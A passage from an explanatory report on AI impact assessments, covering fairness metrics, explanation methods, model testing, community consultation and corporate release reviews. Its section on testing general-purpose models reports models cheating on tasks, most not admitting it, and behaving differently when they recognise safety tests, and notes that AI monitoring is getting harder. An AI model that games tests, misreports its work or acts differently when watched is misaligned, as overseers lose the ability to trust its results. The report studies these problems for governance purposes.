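| Qualified applicants rejected | 20 | 100 |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 5% | 25% |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 120 | 120 |

The selection rates are 50% for group A and 42% for group B, a ratio of 0.84, so the filter passes. But it is five times as likely to reject a qualified person from group B as one from group A. The rule doesn't detect this because it is based on how many people are selected, regardless of whether they are qualified. The filter selects 120 unqualified people from each group, so the whole difference falls on qualified applicants. Their selection rates are 95% and 75%, a ratio of 0.79, so the filter would fail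 if the rule were applied only to them.

The rule also doesn't account for chance. It passes a filter with a gap of eight percentage points, although a gap at least that large would occur in only about one in 3,000 tests of this size if the filter treated both groups alike. With ten applicants in each group, a filter that selected five from one and three from the other would fail with a ratio of 0.6, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

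A filter that makes no mistakes can also fail. If 500 people in group A and 350 in group B were qualified, and the filter selected exactly those people, the ratio would be 0.7. Before accepting accuracy as a defence, an assessor should check how the employer defines "qualified", because a requirement for unbroken employment may itself be unfair to carers.

Results for large groups can hide harm to smaller ones, a problem that researchers call "fairness gerrymandering". For example, a filter might screen equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and select 50% of the Black men and white women but 30% of the Black women and white men. Men and women then have the same selection rate of 40%, as do Black and white applicants. The filter gets a perfect ratio of 1 on both sex and race, even though it selects Black women only three-fifths as often as Black men.

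An employer should therefore report error rates for qualified applicants alongside selection rates, and check combinations of groups where the samples are large enough. This requires data on characteristics such as race and age, which data protection law may restrict. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge the conflict and point to methods for measuring fairness while protecting sensitive data.

### Explanations that can mislead

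Many assessments also include questions about how a system reaches its decisions. SHAP and LIME are popular methods for answering these questions because they work with any type of model.

SHAP uses a method that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing credit among the players in a cooperative game. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players. For each input, it averages the change in the model's output when that input is added, over every order in which the inputs could be added.

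Suppose the hiring filter gives a typical applicant 50 points and gives one woman 40. Her file lists a three-year career gap and the date her last job ended, which convey the same fact. Either input alone lowers her score by 10 points, and adding the second changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be added, each accounts for 5 points of the drop. But if the developer leaves the date out of the explanation as redundant, the career gap accounts for all 10 points and looks twice as important, even though the filter and the applicant have not changed.

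Users can also misread the numbers. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values meant. Some trusted the results anyway because the tools were popular.

LIME, which dates from 2016, explains an AI system's decisions one at a time. It tries random variations on a case, records the system's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Because the variations are random, a second run on the same case can produce a different explanation. Researchers have also found ways to manipulate the explanations.

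Both methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler, linear one, which may not reflect how the original works. They can still help developers find faults, such as an input that affects the result when it shouldn't. But their results are weak evidence of why the filter rejected a particular person. A more direct check is to remove every trace of the career gap from her application, run the filter again and see whether her score rises. For high-stakes decisions, some of the researchers whom Kaye and Dixon cite recommend using a model that people can interpret directly, where possible.

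Better documentation would help users avoid unsuitable measures. Kaye and Dixon want each tool's documentation to list its developer, its release date, the results of any validation, the uses it suits and doesn't suit, and its funders. Naming the funders matters because companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google have developed some of the measurement methods and many of the systems people use them on.

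### Faults that appear only in use

Good documentation won't reveal every fault. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) compares how organisations in Canada, Chile and Singapore put their tools into practice. It looks at how users interpret the measures and at users' interests and motivations. It concludes that tools need adequate assessment before release, but that some shortcomings may stay hidden until people use the tools in context.

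*When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples* (Kaye, 2024) describes SUSESO, a Chilean agency where about 80 people handle some 200,000 medical claims a year. Many claimants have low incomes and need the money to cover wages lost during sick leave. In 2023 SUSESO hired suppliers to build a model for managing these claims and to audit another that it already used for mental health claims.

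SUSESO had to buy these services through a bidding template from ChileCompra, the government's purchasing agency. The template required checks on bias and transparency. Under the accompanying guidance, the public body, not the supplier, was to choose the fairness measures, which makes it harder for a supplier to pick a test its product will pass.

The measures for SUSESO's models included statistical parity difference, which is one group's rate minus another's, and disparate impact ratio, which is one rate divided by the other. For the two groups of job applicants above, the results would be eight percentage points and 0.84. Neither measure accounts for whether a claim is valid, so a model that wrongly refused a quarter of valid claims in every group could get a perfect score on both.

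Rodrigo Moya, who managed the projects, told Kaye that people could use a good fairness result to argue for removing humans from the decision altogether. The template included no guidance on how staff and models should work together. Moya also thought it put too much weight on price and too little on a supplier's experience with bias, security and transparency.

Moya nevertheless credited the template with making suppliers analyse impacts and document their work, and with persuading colleagues in other units, such as finance, that these questions mattered. Suppliers needed this prompting. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) reports that many potential vendors, including large ones, were unfamiliar with AI ethics and the related requirements. But ChileCompra withdrew the template in December 2023, after about a year, to adapt it to a new procurement law.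 The guidance it published that month was voluntary.

### Testing general-purpose models

A hiring filter does one job, so a team can test it on that job. General-purpose models are harder to test because people use them for many things. If the benefits agency built a chat assistant on such a model, the developer's published tests might cover coding, science questions and dangerous requests, but not the agency's rules on part-time work. Elham Tabassi of NIST, quoted by Hendrix, said that testing a system in a laboratory, away from its context of use, won't be enough to show how it interacts with the people who use it or are affected by it.

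Results also depend on how a question is worded. A claimant who asks "Can I work while on benefits?" may get a correct answer, while one who writes "my sister gave me a few shifts, is that ok" may not. The agency should word questions on each topic in several ways and repeat each question, using the same model version, instructions and documents as the live assistant will. Fifty topics, four wordings and five repeats would give staff 1,000 answers to check. They should report results for the worst wording as well as the average, because one group of claimants may tend to use that wording.

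A single added sentence can change a model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The comparison used only one task environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

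Models can also recognise tests without being told. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that recognises a safety test can behave worse than usual, although an assessor might expect it to behave better.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, with correct and false descriptions moving the results in opposite directions.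 The sentence that peralice added also hinted at the test's purpose, which may be why it had such a large effect.

An assessor therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves a little worse in real use. The benefits agency could instead have staff check a random sample of real conversations each month. If 2% of answers were wrong before launch and 6% are wrong in use, the test underestimated the error rate and the agency should update its assessment.

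A model can also get a high score by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. Testers need to examine how a model reached its answer, because the score may not show whether it solved the task.

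Checking the answers may become more difficult. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor an AI agent by reading its actions and written reasoning. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

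Developers can combine several methods so that they rely less on any one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits together, and explains where each falls short. Companies use test results when deciding whether to release a model, so an unrepresentative test can distort that decision.

### A prototype for outside assurance

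Tests can't check some answers on a form, such as whether investigators have time to question a fraud score, because that depends on how the benefits agency organises their work. In January 2026, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way for outsiders to examine both the system and the organisation around it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* calls this assurance to distinguish it from an audit. In their terms, an audit mainly looks for failures in a system's results after launch, as with the bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring tools. Assurance also covers the process of building and running a system, can take place at any stage, and aims to improve it.

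The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of a system's life. An interview protocol provides questions for each group involved, from leaders and developers to end users and affected communities, about whether people have met those responsibilities. Assessors also examine data, models and test results. They then rate the team's process and the system's results using a maturity matrix, a scoring guide that describes good practice at every stage. "Maturity" here refers to the system and the work behind it, not to an assessment tool. The fourth part is a template for a report that recommends improvements.

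For the welfare model, an assessor could ask a manager how long investigators spend on each flagged claim, ask the investigators the same question, and compare both answers with the case log. If the manager estimates 30 minutes and the log shows four, the agency needs to correct its answer about human oversight.

Kim and colleagues tried the process on a large company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is sound and comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation and can find problems specific to a system. In the trials, they also found that assessors need some flexibility in applying it and that the timing of an assessment matters.

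This is more testing than most AI governance tools get, but the researchers who designed the process also ran both trials, and the experts judged how usable it seemed without carrying out an assessment. Kim and colleagues don't try to show that a better process causes better results, because they say that would take long-term studies in several fields. A cheaper next step would be to give independent assessors a system with faults its developers already know about, and count how many the assessors find.

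## Involving affected people and civil society organisations

To find out how a stopped payment affects claimants, the benefits agency has to ask them. It must decide whom to invite, when to involve them, what to tell them, how to pay them and how much say to give them.

### Whom to ask, when and on what terms

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), a report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, points to a mapping method from the Danish Institute for Human Rights that helps a team find the people whom a system affects most and who have the least influence over it. For the welfare model, these people would include claimants whose payments the agency has wrongly stopped before. Charities can speak for them, but may send their more confident or better-off members, which the legal scholars Kaminski and Malgieri call "elite capture".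 The agency should therefore hear from a debt adviser, who has seen hundreds of cases, and also from claimants who have never met an adviser. The *Outreach Plan* from the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab at the research institute Data & Society adds workers whose jobs will change, in this case the fraud investigators.

Affected people can change more when an agency involves them early. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written with the GovAI Coalition for city staff, recommends starting while an agency is still defining the problem. Claimants could then argue for a simpler claim form instead of a fraud model. When the agency asks suppliers for information, it can include questions based on claimants' worries. After it has signed a contract, claimants may only be able to influence the model's threshold, the letters sent to them and the complaints process.

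The toolkit provides for two sessions of up to 90 minutes with each group. The first is an introduction to AI, and the second is a discussion of the system. The second probably matters more. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* describes three trials in which people without technical expertise could challenge a system's premise and foresee its effects. Claimants need to know what triggers a flag, when payment stops and how often the model is wrong.

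Data & Society's budget includes gift cards for participants, a fee for the community organisation, interpreters, childcare and a room that disabled people can use. An agency that pays benefit claimants to take part should also check that the money won't reduce their benefits. Russo Botero and Scott report a proposal to fund participation from fines on large technology companies or taxes on firms whose products put rights at risk. Such funding would help small organisations that can't afford consultation, and would make participants less dependent on the body they are assessing.

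The last choice is how much power participants have:

| Arrangement | What happens with the welfare model | Who decides whether to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The agency publishes its assessment and explains the model to claimants | The agency |
| Consulting | The agency asks claimants for comments and says how it used them | The agency |
| Deciding jointly | Claimants sit on a board whose agreement the agency needs before launch | The agency and the board |
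| Community-led assessment | A claimants' group chooses the questions, gathers the evidence and publishes the findings | Usually still the agency |

The format of a workshop doesn't show how much power participants have, since a workshop could belong to any row. A better indication is whether they can refuse the system. Community-led work gives people control of the assessment but not necessarily of the system. Data & Society lists such projects on the effects of data centres and on algorithms that set wages.

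A government could convene a citizens' assembly on a wider question, such as whether the state should score claimants for fraud at all. Ireland's assembly of 99 people recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Such assemblies take months or years, which is too long to hold one for every software purchase.

### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers to name the groups that a system is likely to affect, but not to consult them or anyone else. As ECNL explains, the Act only encourages participation, in Recital 96, which is part of its non-binding introduction. The GDPR goes slightly further for data protection impact assessments, because organisations must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

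Rights groups had wanted much more. Russo Botero and Scott, who worked with a coalition of 17 Spanish organisations, call for affected groups and outside experts to discuss each system with the deployer. They want the deployer to address the concerns raised, give reasons for its decisions and always keep open the option of not deploying. They also want people to be able to challenge the result. Their request covers every assessment that a deployer carries out with the official template, whereas ENNHRI asked for consultation on the template itself.

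An organisation can offer evidence even if it has no right to take part. ECNL suggests that migrant groups could explain how mismatched documents or informal housing lead a fraud model to flag honest people. Article 27 requires deployers to identify specific risks, so an agency that ignored such an offer would find it harder to defend an assessment that missed those risks.

### The five phases of the ECNL guide

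ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, gives consultation a much larger role than the law does. It is mainly for public authorities. Four of its five phases happen in sequence, and the fifth, consultation with affected groups, continues throughout. The last column of the table below gives examples for the welfare model.

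| Phase | What the deployer does | What claimants could add |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Chooses the team, the people to consult, the resources and the exact use to assess | Which groups the agency has forgotten |
| Assessing and mitigating impacts | Works through scenarios, rates severity and likelihood, and chooses safeguards | That an emergency payment by bank transfer won't reach people without an account |
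| Deployment decision and public reporting | Decides whether the remaining risks are proportionate, and publishes a summary | Whether the summary reports their objections fairly |
| Monitoring and review | Checks for harm, tests whether the safeguards work and updates the assessment | Which problems have appeared since launch |

According to the guide, the assessment should inform the decision to deploy, not justify it afterwards. Readers can check this in the finished document. By ECNL's criteria, a strong FRIA explains how the deployer used the comments it received and why it rejected less intrusive options, including not using AI. A list of the organisations consulted does not show either of these things. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute also looks for a team with a mandate to advise against deployment.

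The guide has no legal force, though, and even a deployer that follows it chooses whom to consult and makes the final decision.

### A panel of patients for NHS imaging data

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed a procedure that would give developers a stronger reason to listen. The NHS was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans for building and testing AI. Under the design in Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), researchers and companies would have to complete an impact assessment before they could use the scans. It has seven steps:

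1. The developers spend three to five hours describing best and worst cases, possible harms and ways to reduce them.
2. A data access committee, run by the NHS, turns away inadequate applications.
3. Between eight and 12 patients and members of the public discuss the project at a workshop.
4. The developers revise their assessment.
5. The committee decides whether to grant access.
6. The NHS publishes the assessments of successful applicants.
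7. The developers revisit theirs after two years, or sooner if the project changes significantly.

The workshop has rules to stop the developers from dominating it. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's user guide, *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), panel members are paid and attend a two-hour induction beforehand. At the three-hour workshop, the developers present their project in plain English for 20 minutes and take questions for another 20. They then listen while the panel discusses who could benefit or suffer, and speak only if the facilitator needs a technical or factual point. An independent specialist in technology and society helps the panel explore the possible effects.

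An NHS rapporteur writes a separate account of the workshop, and the panel checks that account before it goes to the committee, so the developers can't leave an awkward objection out of the record. The panel also reviews the developers' plans for reducing harm. It has no veto, but its views reach the committee, which can withhold something the developers need. A government could do the same for the welfare model by releasing the money only after an independent committee has read a rapporteur's account of what claimants said.

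The process is difficult to scale because each project needs its own workshop, and the NHS AI Lab, which commissioned the design, worried about receiving too many applications. If it held workshops only for the riskiest projects, officials would have to guess which those were before hearing from patients. Data access committees also tend to concentrate on privacy, so members would need to learn about other harms. Because the NHS would publish only successful applications in full, outsiders would learn little about the projects that patients had helped to stop.

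The institute published the procedure before anyone had tested it. The NHS Transformation Directorate later described a trial for national imaging collections, such as its database of Covid-19 chest scans. It would be useful to learn from such a trial how many projects changed after the workshop and how they changed.

### San José's street cameras

The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab has tested community consultation on a live project in San José, California. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that in July 2023 the city council told staff to evaluate whether AI could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The first phase ran from December 2023 to July 2024, mostly in one council district, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot AI Object Detection Initiative Status Report* (2025). A city vehicle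 filmed the streets, and several companies used the footage to train software to detect potholes, illegal dumping, tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

The city's digital privacy office worked with the lab so that community organisations could respond before the city adopted the technology more widely. The lab heard mainly from residents working for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations representing homeless people. Many residents feared that the city would use the system to punish people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They also questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters.

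While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* reported on the pilot. Planetizen's *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps* (2024) says that city officials and housing advocates told the newspaper the pilot was the first of its kind in the country. After a public outcry, the city shifted its aims from lived-in vehicles and encampments to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese, writing for Data & Society, acknowledge that the article did more than the institute's own assessment to make the city act. The assessment may still have helped the city choose a new direction.

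It is less clear how far the city changed course. City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), a press release from that September, still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the software was trained to detect. Dorsey (2025), in *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions*, also listed them. Both may have been repeating the pilot's original aims. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, by a fellow working in the mayor's office, mentions potholes, graffiti and illegal dumping instead, and describes plans to ask residents across the city what else the software should detect.

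The 97% in the press release is the system's accuracy on potholes, which is not relevant to the residents' question about enforcement. Removing a category from the software wouldn't fully resolve that question either, because the vehicles would still appear in the footage. Under the City of San José's data rules for the pilot, police don't monitor the footage but may request stored recordings. Residents would have had firmer protection if the city had committed to a deletion date, limits on police requests and public notice before adding new detection categories.

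### Canada's visa triage system

Canada publishes its completed assessments, so outsiders can compare them with the experiences of people in the system. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for software that sorts overseas applications for temporary resident visas by complexity. The software can find some applicants eligible automatically, but an officer makes the final decision on every application, and only officers can refuse one.

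Das and colleagues examined how the immigration department's Canadian AIA and a peer review by the National Research Council each described official procedures, human discretion and the algorithm. They then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and used software to group them by topic. They closely read the three groups specifically about temporary visas, which made up about 5% of the posts.

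The department's assessment rated the system Level II, or moderate impact, and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department justified the second rating by saying the software only sorts applications and makes favourable findings, in line with the law. It had consulted academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers, among others, but Das and colleagues mention no consultation with applicants. Only nine of the form's 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, which leaves little room to describe applicants' experiences.

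Das and colleagues identify three asymmetries between the official account and the applicants' accounts.

The first, epistemic asymmetry, is about who can understand a decision. The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, because its rules are easy to inspect. Applicants can't inspect the rules, so they try to work out the criteria from one another's refusals. One user described a friend who reported having C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover and was refused a transit visa, partly for insufficient funds. The user asked, "Is this not enough?"

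Jurisdictional asymmetry concerns where applicants come from. The department describes one procedure for everyone, but applicants wonder whether their nationality, the country they apply from or an existing US visa affects how long they wait. The assessment covers gender bias but contains little about nationality or wealth.

Temporal-relational asymmetry concerns what waiting does to people's lives. The department treats the effects as reversible, but a delay can last until the reason for the trip has passed. Earlier in the year, the department had refused visas to the parents of a pregnant woman who wanted them with her for a birth in November. A visa in December would reverse the refusal, but her parents would have missed the birth.

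The Reddit posts don't represent all applicants, because people who are approved quickly have less reason to post and Das and colleagues couldn't recover deleted posts. The posts also don't show that the software caused any refusal or delay, since officers make the refusals and applicants rarely mention an algorithm. The department could fairly reply that it was rating a sorting tool, not the whole visa system, although sorting helps determine who waits. It could test the applicants' suspicions by publishing waiting times from before and after it introduced the software, broken down by nationality and complexity tier.

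### Which concerns an assessment can address

Civil society organisations have raised many other concerns about AI systems and their assessment. Development teams can address some of these themselves, but others need a regulator, a court or a change in the law.

| Concern | Can an assessment address it? |
|---|---|
| The system makes more mistakes about some groups | Yes, if the team tests those groups separately and acts on the results |
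| People don't know that a system is scoring them | Yes, by making notice a condition of launch |
| The form overlooks harms such as long waits | Yes, if affected people help choose what the team measures |
| Consultation drains small organisations | Yes, if the budget pays them |
| Nobody asks whether the system is needed | Yes, if the assessment starts before the purchase and can end in a refusal |
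| The deployer judges itself | Partly, because participants can object but only an independent body can overrule it |
| Police or other agencies reuse the data | Partly, because promised limits need a contract or law behind them |
| The public can't read the assessment | Partly, because a deployer can publish it voluntarily but many don't have to |
| Too few systems need an assessment | No, that takes a change in the law |
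| The deployer ignores the findings | No, someone else must be able to impose consequences |
| The real problem is poverty or a lack of housing | No, though the team can record that the money might do more good elsewhere |

RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, illustrates the first two concerns. It estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and staff use the estimate when considering temporary release and parole. Russo Botero and Scott report that outside studies found it tended to overestimate the risk, and that prisoners received no information about how it assessed them. An assessment could have required the prison service to give prisoners this information and to compare the tool's predictions with how many prisoners later reoffended.

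ECNL's *Indicators for human rights impact assessments* (2023) includes a check that an organisation discusses with civil society and affected groups whether a system is needed.

San José's residents discussed rents and shelter places as well as the cameras. An impact assessment can't provide housing, but it would be a mistake to leave these comments out as irrelevant. If residents say that the city lacks shelter places, officials should doubt any claim that finding more lived-in vehicles will help the people inside them.

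### Does taking part legitimise a bad decision?

Some organisations hesitate to take part because the deployer may use their presence as evidence of public support. Consultation may make a system look more acceptable even if nothing people said could have changed it. Russo Botero and Scott describe this as a risk of regulatory capture, in which a rule ends up serving the industry it was meant to control. They consider the risk particularly high for FRIAs, because deployers assess themselves.

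The San José case gives this argument some support. City staff told Young and Kneese that impact assessments can help prevent a public backlash, but the city changed its plans because of a backlash. If residents had raised their objections only in a quiet meeting with officials, the city might have had less reason to act.

People who take part reply that staying away also has drawbacks. In Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, researchers ask whether their involvement is a form of harm reduction. Young and Kneese argue that meeting residents makes staff more sensitive to public concerns, and that slowing a project down can be valuable in itself. ECNL says that participation creates a record of what the deployer was told, which makes weak practice easier to challenge later. These benefits are plausible, but the claims come mostly from organisations that run or promote such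 assessments.

Outside criticism isn't a reliable alternative to taking part in a developer's assessment. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with audits by journalists, civil society and others, and found that only some led to accountability. Auditors who have no contract with the company can choose what to audit, but they struggle to get information and may face retaliation. An organisation that takes part gets better access but may find it harder to criticise the company.

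*Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022) suggests that some participation is better than none. This is probably true for the agency, which will learn something from almost any meeting, but not always for a charity that gives up a week of an adviser's time and lets the agency use its name.

The objection is therefore strongest when the agency has already made every important decision. Before accepting an invitation, a charity should ask which decisions are still open, who will make them and whether that person can cancel the project. It should also get written agreement that the agency will answer its objections and that the charity can publish its own account or withdraw.

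Suppose the benefits agency has signed a five-year contract for the fraud model and invites a debt charity to comment on the letters to claimants. The charity might accept, because a clearer letter could help someone get an emergency payment sooner. But it should insist that the agency say the charity reviewed the letters, not the model.

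## How companies turn findings into release decisions

Affected people can influence an assessment, but company managers decide whether to release the product. If the assessment finds a serious harm, someone needs both the authority and an incentive to delay the launch.

### From the form to the release

Suppose the supplier of the supermarket's hiring filter wants to add a feature that scores applicants' video interviews. In a company with a working review process, the feature would go through five steps:

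1. The product team completes the form. It describes the feature, the applicants and the possible harms, such as lower scores for people who stammer.
2. A reviewer from outside the team questions the answers. She asks how many people who stammer took part in the tests, and learns that none did.
3. They agree on mitigations, each with an owner and a deadline. An engineer will test the feature on 200 recordings of people who stammer, and the sales team will require customers to offer a written alternative.
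4. A senior manager reads what risk remains and either accepts it in writing or refuses.
5. The company releases the feature, holds it until the work is finished, or drops it.

A company can follow all five steps and still let the product team decide whether to release. If the reviewer can only advise, the product manager can ignore her. If she reports to the head of product, objecting to a release means telling her own boss to miss a deadline. A better rule is that her objection blocks the release until an executive senior to both sides overrules it in writing. That executive is then accountable if the feature causes harm.

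A company can also release a system it had decided to hold without anyone explicitly changing the decision, for example when the team promises to finish the stammer test after launch. The company has then accepted the risk, and the record should name the person who accepted it.

### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft has a Responsible AI Impact Assessment template and guide for its product teams. Its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes three kinds of use that need extra care. "Restricted" uses are subject to specific limits. "Sensitive" uses could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, and teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about them. "Unsupported" uses are foreseeable uses that the system was not designed or tested for, or that Microsoft advises customers to avoid. For a hiring filter, screening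 applicants would be a sensitive use, and using old scores to choose whom to dismiss would probably be unsupported.

Microsoft puts its generative AI products through a general review before release. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an internal tool gives them the requirements for the product's level of risk. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 of these cases between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

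A separate programme reviews sensitive uses. It covers products whose foreseeable use or misuse could have a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The programme received more than 450 cases in the same 12 months, about a quarter of all submissions since 2019. More than 30% of them involved AI agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were products built for a particular customer.

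Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives, oversees the work every quarter. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also brief a committee of the board. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and head of AI, lead the council, which has enough authority to make engineers comply. But a reviewer whose objection to an important product reached the council would have to persuade an executive whose job includes developing AI.

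Microsoft has said it declined to build and deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. But the breakdown of the 450 cases is by technology and industry, so it doesn't show how many products the reviewers changed, delayed or stopped. Microsoft could publish those three numbers without revealing any customer's plans.

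When a few answers determine how much scrutiny a product gets, a lot depends on the sorting rule. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, propose a strict one for organisations that build their own AI agents. A team scores the agent from 1 to 3 on 12 features, such as how sensitive its data is and whether people can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, which calls for measures such as validation by a third party. Minor risks therefore can't hide a severe one, as they can in a total score. (The method also averages the 12 scores, but the average never changes the tier, because any agent with a 2 is already in the middle tier.)

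The rule may be too strict to help companies set priorities. An agent gets a 3 for serving the public or for having a long-term memory, so a museum's chatbot could be in the same tier as an agent that makes bank transfers. Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with an example, and a company should try it on its existing agents to see how many reach the top tier.

### Why findings get stuck

A team can find a harm, want to fix it and still fail to do so. For *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (2024), Ashar, Ginena and colleagues analysed 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming company and interviewed eight engineers, product leaders and staff who supported the assessments. The assessed systems recommended music and podcasts, personalised the service or managed subscriptions.

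The company's form had more than two dozen questions, including ones about unequal results for listeners or musicians and about realistic worst cases. Each product team had a trained representative who helped it complete the form, reviewed the answers and planned work to address the problems. This gave the teams expert help, but it meant the representatives reviewed answers they had helped to write.

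The teams identified harms specific to their products. For example, one system made compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had released a minimum number of tracks, which could cost newer musicians listeners and income. Fraud checks could also cut off genuine subscribers. Ashar and colleagues sort the obstacles to dealing with such problems into three groups:

| Obstacles | What teams reported | Who could help |
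|---|---|---|
| Technical and methods | They didn't know how to measure fairness, what to compare the results with, or how bad a result had to be before they should act | Researchers, and managers who can set limits |
| Infrastructure and operations | They had inherited old systems that they didn't fully understand, lacked data for tests, and depended on systems that other teams ran | A manager with authority over all the teams involved |
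| Resources and priorities | They lacked time and engineers, and other product work competed for both | Executives who set targets and budgets |

More technical guidance would remove only some of these obstacles. For example, a playlist team might find that another team's popularity score puts new artists at a disadvantage. The playlist team can record the problem but can't make the other team change the score. Teams asked for guidance on who should make decisions and how to rank the work. They often struggled to make time for problems they had found themselves until the company made this work an organisation-wide priority.

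Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments with starting projects that improved recommendations and search, reducing data use and adding safety mechanisms. They give no counts for these benefits, and they had helped run the process they studied. They leave to future work how to involve people who may have experienced the harms.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta is responding to the shortage of reviewers' time with automation. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before a product team could send it to billions of users. Under the new process, the team completes a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks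 and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request human review.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. The documents show that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

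Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account, saying in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applies rules that people wrote in advance, for example on deleting data. Issues that it flags, or that the rules don't cover, go to a person.

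The two accounts are partly compatible. Meta doesn't need a meeting every time a product has to delete old data on schedule. But even a good rule gives the wrong result if the answers on the questionnaire are wrong. If a team doesn't realise that teenagers will use its feature, the system may never apply the rules on teenagers. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch, which gives them a reason to treat a difficult project as routine.

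Protti (2026) reports in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. Even a low error rate could therefore affect many products. If Meta carried out 30,000 reviews, automated 90% of them and missed a serious problem in 1% of the automated ones, it would miss 270 serious problems a year. Meta could measure the real rate by having people reassess a random sample of the automated reviews without seeing the system's answers.

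Meta has also cut staff who might do this. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports that the company eliminated an unspecified number of roles in its risk organisation in October 2025. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* gives the reported number as more than 100. Five months later, Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that AI does a first pass in most cases while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. He also described a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".

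The US privacy organisation EPIC objects that AI can't accurately assess risks that arise from how people and technology interact. It argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that these assessments require expertise from several disciplines. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told NPR that companies that want fast, good reviews need more AI, but that people must still check the systems.

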